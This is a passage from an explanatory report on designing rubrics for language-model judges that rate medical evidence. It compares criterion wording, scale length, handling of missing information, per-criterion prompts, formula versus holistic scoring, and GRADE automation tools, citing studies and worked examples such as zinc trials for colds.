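It is hard to keep criteria independent when rating medical evidence. The zinc trials differed widely in how they gave zinc. A model could count this difference once as inconsistency, because it may explain why the results disagree, and again as indirectness, because the results may not apply to a particular lozenge. If the difference should be penalised only once, the rubric has to specify under which criterion.

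A criterion can also be too narrow. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes a system for grading students' programming notebooks, in which a model drafts the rubric from the instructor's solution. These drafts tend to include requirements specific to that solution, such as removing one particular variable, so a second pass makes them more general. A rubric for drug evidence could be too narrow in the same way if its writers had one successful drug in mind.

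Here is a vague criterion for the zinc evidence: "The trials are convincing and show a meaningful benefit (0–10)." It mixes the quality of the trials with the size of the effect, doesn't define "meaningful", and describes none of its eleven levels. A repaired version moves trial quality to a separate criterion and asks the model to compare the average reduction in the length of colds with one day, the smallest benefit that matters for this decision:

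| Rating | When to give it |
|---|---|
| 2 | The estimate and its whole 95% confidence interval are above one day |
| 1 | The estimate is above one day, but the interval includes one day or less |
| 0 | The estimate is one day or less |
| Cannot assess | The review gives no combined estimate or no confidence interval |

The model must also quote the passage that gives the estimate and the interval. The zinc estimate is 2.37 days, with an interval from 0.53 to 4.21, so the rating is 1. The rating would be 2 if the threshold were half a day.

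### How to describe each level

Even a rubric that describes every level can leave out conventions that human raters share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared model and human ratings on seven sets of texts with graded criteria, and on all seven the models agreed more with one another than with the human ratings. On essays by English learners, three language models chose the same level as the human raters 14% to 30% of the time, while individual raters matched the average of their colleagues about 51% of the time. Unwritten conventions are one possible reason, since the human raters worked from each set's original instructions and the models used a rewritten rubric.

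Graded examples can convey some of what a description misses. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this on students' chemistry answers using *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for scoring with rubrics. Adding five graded examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 yes/no decisions. The examples corrected 54 decisions and introduced 32 new errors, so they helped overall but not reliably in any one case.

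### How many levels

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between the average human and average model scores with the intraclass correlation, which falls when one side scores consistently higher than the other. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

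This only weakly supports using few levels. The scale with the largest range came second, and the 0–10 scale did best on one set of chatbot answers. Raters could also give fractions such as 3.5, so the experiment compared scales with different ranges, not different numbers of levels.

*PersistBench* (2026) compared rubrics with 5 to 10 points, using three models on 30 samples. All three models gave the same score on 40.0% of samples with five points and 13.3% with ten. Some of that gap is due to chance, since three judges choosing at random would all agree 4% of the time with five points and 1% with ten. The variance of the scores, adjusted for the length of the scale, was also lowest with five points, but only modestly (0.073 against 0.088 with ten).

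*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) also found that Qwen 2.5-72B agreed well with experts on two-way labels and less well as the rubric gained levels. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, a model chose the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no criterion for factual accuracy, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria. Most of its misses on those four were by one level, since it was within one level of the reference 85% to 93% of the time. The test had only one yes/no criterion, though, and factual accuracy may simply have been easier to judge than the other four.

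Three to five levels per criterion seems a sensible start, mainly because an author can write a distinct description for each level, which nobody can do for all 101 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The total can still be fairly fine-grained, since ten criteria rated 0, 1 or 2 give 21 possible scores.

### Whether to allow "uncertain"

A model may have difficulty choosing a level because the evidence is weak, because the reports leave something out, or because two levels fit equally well. A single "uncertain" label would not show which reason applied. The low end of the scale already covers weak evidence.

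A rubric needs an explicit rule for missing information. Autorubric lets a model answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the user decides how that counts. Suppose a body of evidence meets two of three equally weighted criteria and includes no information on the third. The score is 2/2, or 1.0, if the user skips the third criterion, and 2/3, or 0.67, if the user counts it as zero. Skipping can therefore raise the score when trial reports leave out a weakness. Cochrane's reviewers instead counted poor reporting against the zinc trials.

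In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) measured what happens when a model gets extra labels of this kind. They assembled 16 packages of AI research papers and 96 "takeaways", each a conclusion from a whole package. They checked every takeaway by hand, labelled 61 "moderate" and 35 "weak", and treated these "gold labels" as correct.

Under their guideline, a conclusion is not weak just because it is narrow, which models could easily miss. If a takeaway claims only that a method works on one benchmark, and the papers directly show this, it is moderate even if nobody has tried the method elsewhere. Two annotators agreed on all 12 takeaways that both labelled for strength.

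CalBrief is also the name of the system they tested. A language model first extracts the supporting papers, the role of each paper (a new method or a survey, for example), gaps in the evidence, and mismatches between what a benchmark measures and what a paper concludes from it. A fixed policy then assigns the label by going through these rules in order:

1. If there are no supporting papers, the label is "insufficient evidence".
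2. If there is a relevant gap in outside validation or in the abilities tested, or an unresolved mismatch, the label is "uncertain".
3. If the papers have at least two complementary roles and no serious gap remains, the label is "moderate".
4. In all other cases, the label is "weak".

The system matched the gold label for only 3 of the 96 takeaways, while answering "moderate" every time would have matched 61. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave the same takeaways directly to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash and changed one thing at a time. They scored the results by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "moderate" and "weak". A label's F1 combines precision (how many of the takeaways given that label deserve it) with recall (how many of the takeaways that deserve it get it), and a perfect score is 1.

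| Condition | Macro-F1 | Drop from the row above | Share of the total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, two labels | 0.530 | | |
| Direct prompt, four labels | 0.223 | 0.307 | 63% |
| Four labels plus information on gaps and scope | 0.219 | 0.005 | 1% |
| Full CalBrief system | 0.041 | 0.178 | 36% |

Adding "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" to the options accounts for 63% of the total drop of 0.489, and the drop from this step was statistically significant for every model. Telling the models about gaps and scope accounts for 1%, which could be chance. The remaining 36% is the difference between the models' own four-way labels and the full system's output. The full system has only one figure, not one per model, so a difference in the underlying model could account for part of the 36%.

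The 63% doesn't show that the models judged the evidence worse with four labels. The gold labels are only "moderate" and "weak", so "uncertain" is always scored as wrong, even if it is sensible. A model could label all 61 moderate takeaways "moderate" and all 35 weak ones "uncertain", separating the two groups perfectly, and still get a macro-F1 of only 0.5, because its F1 would be 1 for "moderate" and 0 for "weak". That is lower than the 0.530 the real models averaged with two labels.

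Fu and colleagues therefore also collapsed the four labels into two after the models answered, counting "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" as "weak". This raised Claude Sonnet's macro-F1 in its best four-label condition from 0.270 to 0.647, above the 0.555 it scored when given only two labels. The other two models recovered most of their loss but didn't beat their two-label scores. GPT-4o reached 0.608 at best, against 0.622, and Gemini Flash reached 0.513, against 0.550. So most of the 63% seems to come from the strict marking. It is less clear whether the extra labels also carry useful information, since only one of the three models did better with them.

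Gold labels with four options would show whether a model applies the label "uncertain" to the right takeaways. Fu and colleagues didn't collect them, and doubted that people could apply four strength labels reliably. Their annotators had agreed on only one item in four on another fine-grained task, naming the type of mismatch.

The fixed policy also has problems. Its second rule returns "uncertain" when nobody has validated a finding elsewhere, which contradicts the guideline behind the gold labels. The system labelled only 2 of the 61 moderate takeaways "moderate". The published counts imply that it labelled 54 of the 96 takeaways "insufficient evidence", which the policy reserves for takeaways with no supporting papers. People had verified that the papers at least partly supported these takeaways, so the extraction step probably lost many of the supporting papers, or the code differs from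 the published summary of the policy.

Collapsing also raised the full system's macro-F1, to 0.303 when "uncertain" was counted as "weak" and to 0.529 when it was counted as "moderate". Because the mapping can affect the score this much, anyone who plans to collapse labels should choose it before seeing the results. It may be simpler to ask for a strength rating on every criterion and record missing information in a separate field.

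### Quotations and a frozen text

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, describe three ways scoring with a rubric fails. A model may interpret the same rubric differently from one prompt to the next, which they call drift. It may give ratings that nobody can trace to evidence in the text. It may also use the scale differently from human raters, for example by scoring more strictly. Their system, RULERS, has one stage to address each failure.

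In the first stage, a language model turns the human rubric into a checklist, which the system locks and reuses for every text. For a set of school essays, the checklist has 20 items under four headings. The system computes a hash of the checklist, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.

In the second stage, the model rates each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supports its ratings with quotations. A program checks that each quotation appears in the sentence the model cites. If the five items under a heading get 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, they earn 6 of 10 possible points, which converts to a 4 on the essays' scale of 1 to 6.

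In one essay, a student argues for joining a programme that shipped aid overseas after the Second World War. The model gave the essay a 2 for using evidence from the source text and quoted a sentence about becoming more aware of other countries' needs. It gave only a 1 for explaining how the evidence supports the argument.

A quotation can be genuine and still not support the rating. For example, a trial report may say that researchers "randomly assigned" patients without showing that they hid the next assignment from the staff enrolling patients. Some judgements, such as whether unpublished trials are missing from a review, have no sentence to quote. For criteria like these, RULERS has the model lower its confidence or flag the case for a person to review.

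The third stage uses 200 human-scored texts to fit a mapping from checklist results to the human scale. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores on other texts using quadratic weighted kappa. This is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They tested four models on two sets of essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts generated from data. RULERS beat all four competing methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-4o-mini on the school essays, its kappa was 0.708, compared with 0.458 when the model read the rubric and gave one score.

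Some of this gain comes from the 200 human scores, which the competing methods didn't use. When Hong and colleagues gave those methods the same kind of adjustment, the one-score method rose from 0.458 to 0.541 on the school essays, closing about a third of its gap with RULERS. On the summaries, the best competitor after adjustment scored 0.389, practically the same as RULERS at 0.398.

RULERS had another advantage on the essays. In the worked example, its third stage also uses essay length, while the competitors were adjusted using only their final scores. Longer school essays often get higher marks, so length alone could explain some of the remaining gap, and the paper reports no test that leaves length out.

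Removing any one of the three stages lowered kappa on all four sets of texts, which suggests that each contributes something, but the individual drops are uncertain. Without the locked checklist, kappa on the school essays fell from 0.708 to 0.677, and the second figure has a standard error of 0.045. By a rough calculation, only one of the twelve drops exceeds two standard errors. It occurred on the texts generated from data, where kappa fell from 0.614 to 0.504 without the final stage, which matches the spread of human scores.

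Hong and colleagues also had the model write five different checklists from the same rubric. On the school essays, kappa stayed between 0.696 and 0.707, so the checklist's wording had little effect on average agreement, but individual essays may still have received different scores. Someone comparing two drugs needs both to be scored with the same rubric wording, which is a good reason to keep the rubric fixed even if another version would do equally well on average.

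*Beyond Unit Tests* freezes the rubric after staff have reviewed and edited it and before the model grades anything. Its system stores the final rubric's hash with every grade. For an evidence score, it makes sense to store the model version and the prompt as well. Anyone who changes the rubric after looking at test results needs new test cases, because they may have fitted the wording to the old ones. Freezing also preserves mistakes, such as vague wording in the original rubric.

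### One prompt or one per criterion

A model can rate all the criteria in one prompt or each in a separate prompt. Autorubric takes the second approach, as one of five remedies for common failures:

| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The order of the options affects the choice | Shuffle the options |
| Single judgements are unreliable | Combine several judges |
| The model mixes up criteria | Use a separate prompt for each criterion |
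| The model has too little information | Let it answer that it cannot assess the criterion |
| Nobody can see why it gave a rating | Require a short explanation |

Rao and Callison-Burch tried several combinations of remedies on 80 of their chatbot conversations. Compared with a bare version, the default set raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Some remedies reduced accuracy; Llama did 4.6 points better without shuffling. The choice of model mattered far more, with accuracies of 60.4% for Gemini, 51.0% for GPT and 19.4% for Llama. They ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance, and no combination isolated the effect of separate prompts.

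Criteria judged in the same prompt can influence one another, which is the reason to use separate prompts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a model's verdicts when it judged criteria one at a time with its verdicts when it judged up to ten together. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of criteria, but every verdict matched in only 36% of conversations. Repeating the same prompt would not reveal the problem, because the models gave the same verdict on repeated prompts at least 98% of the time.

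Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct, though. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the US research institute RAND, compared five methods against expert scores:

- The single rubric puts the instructions and the whole scale in one prompt.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- The list of items gives each item its own prompt and a yes/no answer, then adds up the answers.
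- Criteria decomposition has a model break the rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- DSPy, a software tool, searches automatically for a better prompt.

The experiments used five models and four benchmarks: school essays, replies to harmful requests, biology answers, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows GPT-4.1's mean error as a fraction of the scale, so 0.10 means it was off by a tenth of the scale on average. "Split criteria" means decomposition for the first two benchmarks and the list of items for the other two.

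| Benchmark | Single rubric | Split criteria | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

Across all five models, the single rubric had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The study's headline reduction in error, 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the single rubric on these models with the same kind of rubric on weaker ones. It therefore mostly shows the value of a better model.

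The results also aren't evidence against detailed criteria, because the single rubric for the biology answers included the experts' list of up to 22 items, which the model read all at once. In criteria decomposition, a model wrote the sub-criteria, and an algorithm set their weights using 85 synthetic examples. A rubric that experts divided up themselves might do better.

Splitting helped on the biology answers when the model was small. The list of items cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.175 to 0.148, but raised GPT-4o's from 0.131 to 0.146. The error with the list also fell as the lists got longer, although very few questions had long lists. With only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once.

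These models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is limited. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways, and its main conclusions about how these models compare with cheaper classifiers were the same either way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, also concludes that splitting is not always better.

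A single prompt is a reasonable default for a strong model and a rubric with five or six criteria. Separate prompts are worth trying when the list is long, the model is small, or ratings change when someone reorders the criteria. A few dozen bodies of evidence with expert ratings would be enough to detect a large difference between the two approaches, such as the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not a small one.

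## Letting the model judge or adding up points by rule

After a model has rated each criterion, the ratings have to become one score. There are three main ways to do this:

- In holistic scoring, the model gives the overall score itself after reading the evidence and its own ratings.
- With a formula, the model rates each criterion and a program adds up the ratings, usually with weights.
- With rules on extracted numbers, a program turns figures such as sample sizes and confidence intervals into a score. A model may help to find the figures, but it makes no judgement about them.

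The formula and the rules are both mechanical, meaning that the same inputs always give the same score.

### One trial in two papers

Suppose there are three papers on a new cold remedy. The first is the main report of a small trial, and the second is a later analysis of the same patients by the same researchers. The third reports a separate, larger trial that found almost no benefit.

| Paper | Trial | Colds shortened by | Standard error | Model's rating (−3 to 3) |
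|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.0 days | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 2.0 days | 0.8 | 2 |
| 3 | B | 0.2 days | 0.5 | −3 |

A formula that adds the ratings gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the evidence seems to favour the remedy slightly. If trial A counts only once, the total is −1.

Rules applied to extracted numbers can go wrong in the same way. A simple meta-analysis averages the estimates, weighting each by one over its squared standard error. Treating the papers as three trials gives an average reduction of 0.99 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 1.72. Counting trial A once gives 0.71 days, with an interval from −0.13 to 1.54. A rule that lowers the rating when the interval includes zero would lower it only when trial A is counted once.

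A model that reads all three papers might detect that two of them have the same hospitals and the same number of patients, and discount the second. It could also miss the overlap, or detect it in one run and not in the next, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. It is safer to have the model list which papers share a trial, let a person check the list, and have the program count each trial once. Grouping papers by trial registration number also works, unless a paper omits the number.

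Bayes' rule shows why the duplicate matters. Suppose the remedy starts with a 20% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4, and trial A's result is four times as likely if the remedy works as if it doesn't. The rule multiplies the odds by four, which raises the chance to 50%. Multiplying by four again for the second paper raises it to 80%, although nobody has collected new data. A points system can add the logarithms of these factors instead of multiplying them, but both methods require the pieces of evidence to be independent once we know whether the remedy works.

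### What a formula does for repeatability

A formula makes the last step repeatable, but the ratings that go into it can still vary. Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues had a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, now an old model, assess the same systematic reviews 60 times on a checklist of 27 yes/no items. The answers to 18 items never changed, but the other nine each changed at least once, so any total based on those nine could change too.

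Adding up many ratings reduces random error. If ten ratings have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 levels, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.16. But a model that judges a study favorably overall may rate it too highly on every criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes that psychologists first documented this halo effect in human raters. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation for the average is 0.37, so adding up the ratings helps much less.

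*Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) describes a competition between automatic judges of written reports. One team found that reordering the rubric's criteria changed scores far more than repeating the same run, so it averaged the scores from the original and reversed orders. Another team rated about twenty criteria separately and took a weighted sum of the ratings, partly to avoid ties, which it considered a major source of error for judges that rate a report as a whole.

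### Conflicts, penalties and vetoes

In a weighted sum, strengths can make up for weaknesses. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives an example with penalties. Two positive criteria with weights of 10 and 5 get scores of 4 and 2, for a weighted total of 50. A negative criterion with a weight of −10 gets a score of 3, which subtracts 30. The maximum for the positive criteria is 60, so the final score is 100 × (50 − 30) / 60, or 33.3.

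If the negative criterion got the worst score of 4, the total would still be 16.7. That may be reasonable for a small flaw in an answer, but it would be wrong for a body of evidence whose only trial turned out to be fabricated, since the other criteria would then be irrelevant. Larger penalties would help in this case but would also lower the score too much for ordinary weaknesses.

*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses vetoes and caps instead. A language model turns the rubric into a small program before it receives any text to score. The model then rates the text on each criterion, and the program combines the ratings in a fixed order. For example, it might combine accuracy and completeness, then cap the result if the text failed a safety check. For medical evidence, a similar rule could cap the score at "very low" when the only trial has been retracted.

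Chen and colleagues used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to test this on four datasets with reference scores from 1 to 5. The table compares their method with direct scoring in the style of Prometheus, an earlier system, and with whichever of three competing methods ranked the texts best.

| Dataset | Exact agreement: Prometheus-style | Exact agreement: graph | Spearman: best competitor | Spearman: graph |
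|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA answers | 43.30% | 50.05% | 0.669 | 0.659 |
| HelpSteer2 | 38.97% | 43.75% | 0.444 | 0.427 |
| SummEval relevance | 32.70% | 33.32% | 0.424 | 0.386 |
| BiGGen | 43.52% | 44.51% | 0.588 | 0.591 |

The graph matched the reference score more often on all four datasets, but a competing method ranked the texts better on three of them. Fixed rules may bring scores closer to the reference scale without improving the ranking. The graph also matched the reference score exactly more often than a weighted sum did, so the way of combining ratings made some difference. The software checks that the generated program runs, but nobody checks that it means the same as the original rubric, so an expert should read the program before anyone uses it to score evidence.

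The exact weights seem to matter less. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and their ratings fixed and compared four ways of combining them, with and without a hierarchy and an extra weighting step. Across the four methods and two models, the response that people preferred got the higher total between 71.33% and 73.27% of the time. The simplest method, with neither a hierarchy nor extra weighting, was best with one model and only 0.27 percentage points behind the best with the other.

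### The old argument for adding things up

Psychologists were debating whether to combine evidence by judgement or by rule long before language models existed. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which trained people and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades. The formulas generally did better. Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even crude formulas beat expert judgement.

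Dawes calls a linear model "proper" if its weights come from fitting it to known outcomes, and "improper" if they come from anywhere else. Improper weights can be equal, or even random as long as each has the right sign. The variables must first be on a common scale, since adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would leave the grades with almost no effect on the total. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in five studies.

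| Prediction | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

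Equal weights beat the average judge every time and beat fitted weights in three of the four available comparisons. Fitted weights are unreliable when there are few cases. Dawes suggests having at least 15 or 20 cases per variable before expecting fitted weights to beat equal weights. For a rubric with six criteria, that means 90 to 120 bodies of evidence with known outcomes, which few teams would have.

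Equal weights work because moderate changes in weights have little effect on the result. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are reversed. The small differences in Qian and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern.

Dawes argues that the judges did poorly because experts are good at deciding what to look for and coding it, but bad at combining the information. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

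That study is close to scoring evidence with a rubric, but there are two reasons for caution. First, a linear model works well when a higher rating on a criterion always shifts the overall assessment in the same direction, whatever the other ratings are. That condition fails if, say, a large sample makes a good trial more convincing but a badly biased one more misleading. Second, language models may not share people's difficulty with combining information. In the RAND study by Dev and colleagues, a single prompt usually gave lower errors than adding up separate answers. The model's own judgement also did better in DrugKLM's ablation, though the ablation changed too many things at once to settle the question.

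### Broken legs

The standard reply is that formulas miss rare but decisive facts. Meehl himself gave the best-known example. A formula predicts well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. In a body of medical evidence, such a fact could be a retraction, or a note in one paper that the placebo tablets contained some of the drug. A rubric is unlikely to have a criterion for contaminated placebos, but a model that reads the paper might notice the note.

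Dawes knew of no study in which judges had beaten statistical prediction when both used the same codable information. More recent medical evidence is more favourable to judgement. In *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared how well clinicians and models predicted patients' outcomes. The median AUROC was 0.71 for clinicians and 0.73 for the models. Of 124 comparisons, 58 found no significant difference, 35 favoured the clinicians and 31 the models.

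This doesn't clearly refute Dawes, because clinicians can often see things at the bedside that a prediction model doesn't include, so the two may not have had the same information. Of the 41 studies, 39 also had a high risk of bias. The models were better calibrated in the four studies that compared calibration, which matters for anyone who wants to read a score as a probability.

Overrides can help in "broken leg" cases, where one decisive fact should outweigh the formula, but only if the person or model making them can tell such a fact from an ordinary doubt. Obvious mistakes can also make a formula seem worse than it is. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although he knew of no judge who had done better. A reasonable compromise is to let the model override the formula only when it can name and quote the decisive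 fact, and to store both scores. Once outcomes are known, the team can check whether the overrides improved the scores.

### Decision rules for GRADE

GRADE is a natural place to try mechanical rules, since reviewers already work through a list of domains and add or subtract levels. In *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) wrote decision rules for three domains: study limitations (GRADE's risk of bias), indirectness and inconsistency. They tested the rules on 374 direct comparisons (pairs of treatments that trials had compared head to head) in two network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once.

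The inputs were ratings of each study's risk of bias and indirectness, and statistics on how much the studies' results varied. Two reviewers rated indirectness and settled any disagreements. The rules then produced suggested ratings for each domain and for the overall certainty. Two raters viewed plots of the data alongside the suggested ratings, which they could confirm or change.

The suggestions matched the raters' consensus for all 292 comparisons that had only one study. For the other 82, agreement was 99% to 100% on each domain and 96% on the overall rating (about 79 comparisons). Across all 374 comparisons, agreement on the overall rating was about 99%.

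The single-study comparisons make that 99% look more impressive than it is. With only one study, there are no other results to combine or check for inconsistency, so the rules mainly carry over ratings that already exist for that study. The 82 other comparisons test the rules better, but there are so few that the 96% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90% to 99%. The interval would probably be wider if the calculation allowed for comparisons that share studies.

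The raters also saw the suggested rating before they gave their own. They may have agreed because the rules were right, or because it was easier to confirm a plausible suggestion than to change it. Separating these explanations would require some raters to work without seeing the suggestions. The results show that the rules can save work once people have judged the individual studies, but not that software can make those judgements.

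The rules in this test left out imprecision. *A Novel Semi-Automated Approach for Trial Identification* (Kamso, 2024), a doctoral thesis on early rheumatoid arthritis, adds an automated method for it. It also extends the approach to indirect evidence, where trials have compared two treatments with a third but not with each other.

Agreement was much lower for URSE, a tool that applies an adapted version of GRADE to systematic reviews of randomised trials. In *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025), its developers compared its ratings with those of human evaluators for 115 Cochrane reviews. The ratings agreed 63.2% of the time, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.44.

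URSE did better on the separate inputs than on the final rating:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Methodological quality of the review | 0.98 |
| Imprecision, based on the number of participants | 0.97 |
| Variation between results, measured by I² | 0.90 |
| Risk of bias | 0.73 |

If mistakes on the four inputs were independent, URSE would get all four right in 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.73 of cases, or 62%. That is close to 63.2%, so errors in the inputs could account for most of the disagreement. The match may be partly a coincidence, because some mistakes wouldn't change the final level and others could cancel out. Differences between the adapted rules and standard GRADE could also cause some of the disagreement. For example, a count of participants doesn't show whether a confidence interval crosses an important threshold.

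The two studies don't contradict each other, because Kamso and colleagues applied their rules to ratings that people had already made and showed the raters the results, whereas URSE had to match ratings from many Cochrane reviews. Cochrane's review teams may also have used different thresholds, in which case no fixed rule could match them all. URSE's developers recommend combining it with human evaluation and advise against full automation, because GRADE depends on context and some subjective judgement.

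CalBrief's fixed policy is an even clearer example of rules that are repeatable but usually wrong. Teams that build a rule-based score should therefore check the extracted inputs separately from the final rating.

### GRADErater and the choices left to people

The GRADE Working Group is developing an official tool called GRADErater (GRADE Rating Automation Through Enhanced Reasoning). In *AI-enabled GRADE*, Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe its decision rules, which cover each domain of certainty for ordinary and network meta-analyses. They took the rules from official GRADE sources and had GRADE experts validate them. Their principles for the tool include transparency, human oversight and compliance with current GRADE guidance.

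A first version of GRADErater is online, and the developers are evaluating its rules and interface. They plan to revise it and present it to the Working Group before seeking formal approval. Generative AI features and a link to GRADEpro, the existing software for GRADE tables, are planned for later. GRADErater therefore starts out closer to rules on extracted numbers than to holistic scoring by a language model.

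Commercial products are developing faster. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, describes a feature that uses the GRADE framework to rate medical literature in real time. But *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a review that searched databases up to February 2025, found twelve tools, half of which were experimental and needed human oversight.

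Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, argues that people must stay closely involved. His group is building an AI tool for rating certainty too, and the work has convinced him that a reviewer has to specify and check a great deal. His list includes:

- the original question, and the source for patients' risk without treatment
- the threshold for rating certainty and, where relevant, the smallest important difference for every outcome
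- how close to zero an estimate must be to count as "little or no effect"
- when to rate down because biased studies dominate the evidence
- which subgroups to examine, and which of them should benefit more
- whether to use a fixed-effect or random-effects model.

Even the last of these can change the result a lot. For the cold remedy, the estimate of 0.71 days (interval −0.13 to 1.54) came from a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that both trials estimate the same true effect. A common random-effects method, which lets the true effect differ between trials, gives 0.99 days (interval −0.76 to 2.74). The second interval is more than twice as wide, so a rule for imprecision could treat the same two trials differently.

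Guyatt's argument is compatible with most of what Dawes says. Nearly everything on the list concerns what to look for and how to code it, which Dawes thinks experts do best. Reviewers could make these choices in advance and then combine the coded items with a fixed rule. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting systematic reviews, already asks reviewers to describe the decision rules behind their certainty ratings. It also asks them to report how they used any automated tool and how well it performs.

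Guyatt also wants the AI to justify all its key decisions so that a person can check them. This protects against errors in unusual cases that a scoring rule doesn't account for, but only if the person does check. A review team could test whether its raters check by occasionally showing them a deliberately wrong suggestion and counting how often they correct it.

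## Asking for reasoning before the score

Written reasoning gives a person something to check. It can also change the score, but only if it comes first, because each token a language model writes depends on the text before it.

### How reasoning could help or hurt

A model that returns only a score for the zinc evidence might base it mainly on the large average effect. If the model first writes that the confidence interval is wide and the trials disagree, its score can take both problems into account.

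Before reasoning, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, but afterwards it can estimate whether its particular answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give both estimates. On questions unlike its training data, the model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes go in the right direction, but they are small for a model trained specifically for this task.

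The main danger is that the model commits to a conclusion too early. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) describes how this could happen. The first few words of the reasoning favour one conclusion, later words tend to be consistent with them, and the model grows more confident as the text becomes more one-sided. Suppose the first impression is right 60% of the time and the model starts out 70% confident. If the reasoning only adds arguments for that impression, confidence might rise to 90% while accuracy stays at 60%, widening the gap between them from 10 points to 30.

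In one test question, Hiremath and Hiremath state that all A are B and all B are C, then ask whether all C are A. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered yes with complete confidence, both without reasoning and after a short chain of thought. They acknowledge that real models sometimes change course partway through their reasoning.

### Reasoning that may not explain the score

A sensible explanation doesn't prove that the model used it to choose the score. A model might write an accurate paragraph about inconsistent zinc trials, then rate the evidence "low" only because Cochrane's rating was in its training data. One test is to delete or alter the paragraph and have the model score the evidence again. If the score stays the same across many such cases, the written reasoning probably had little influence on it.

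A model's internal activations can also contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. On factual questions, the probe's estimates were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

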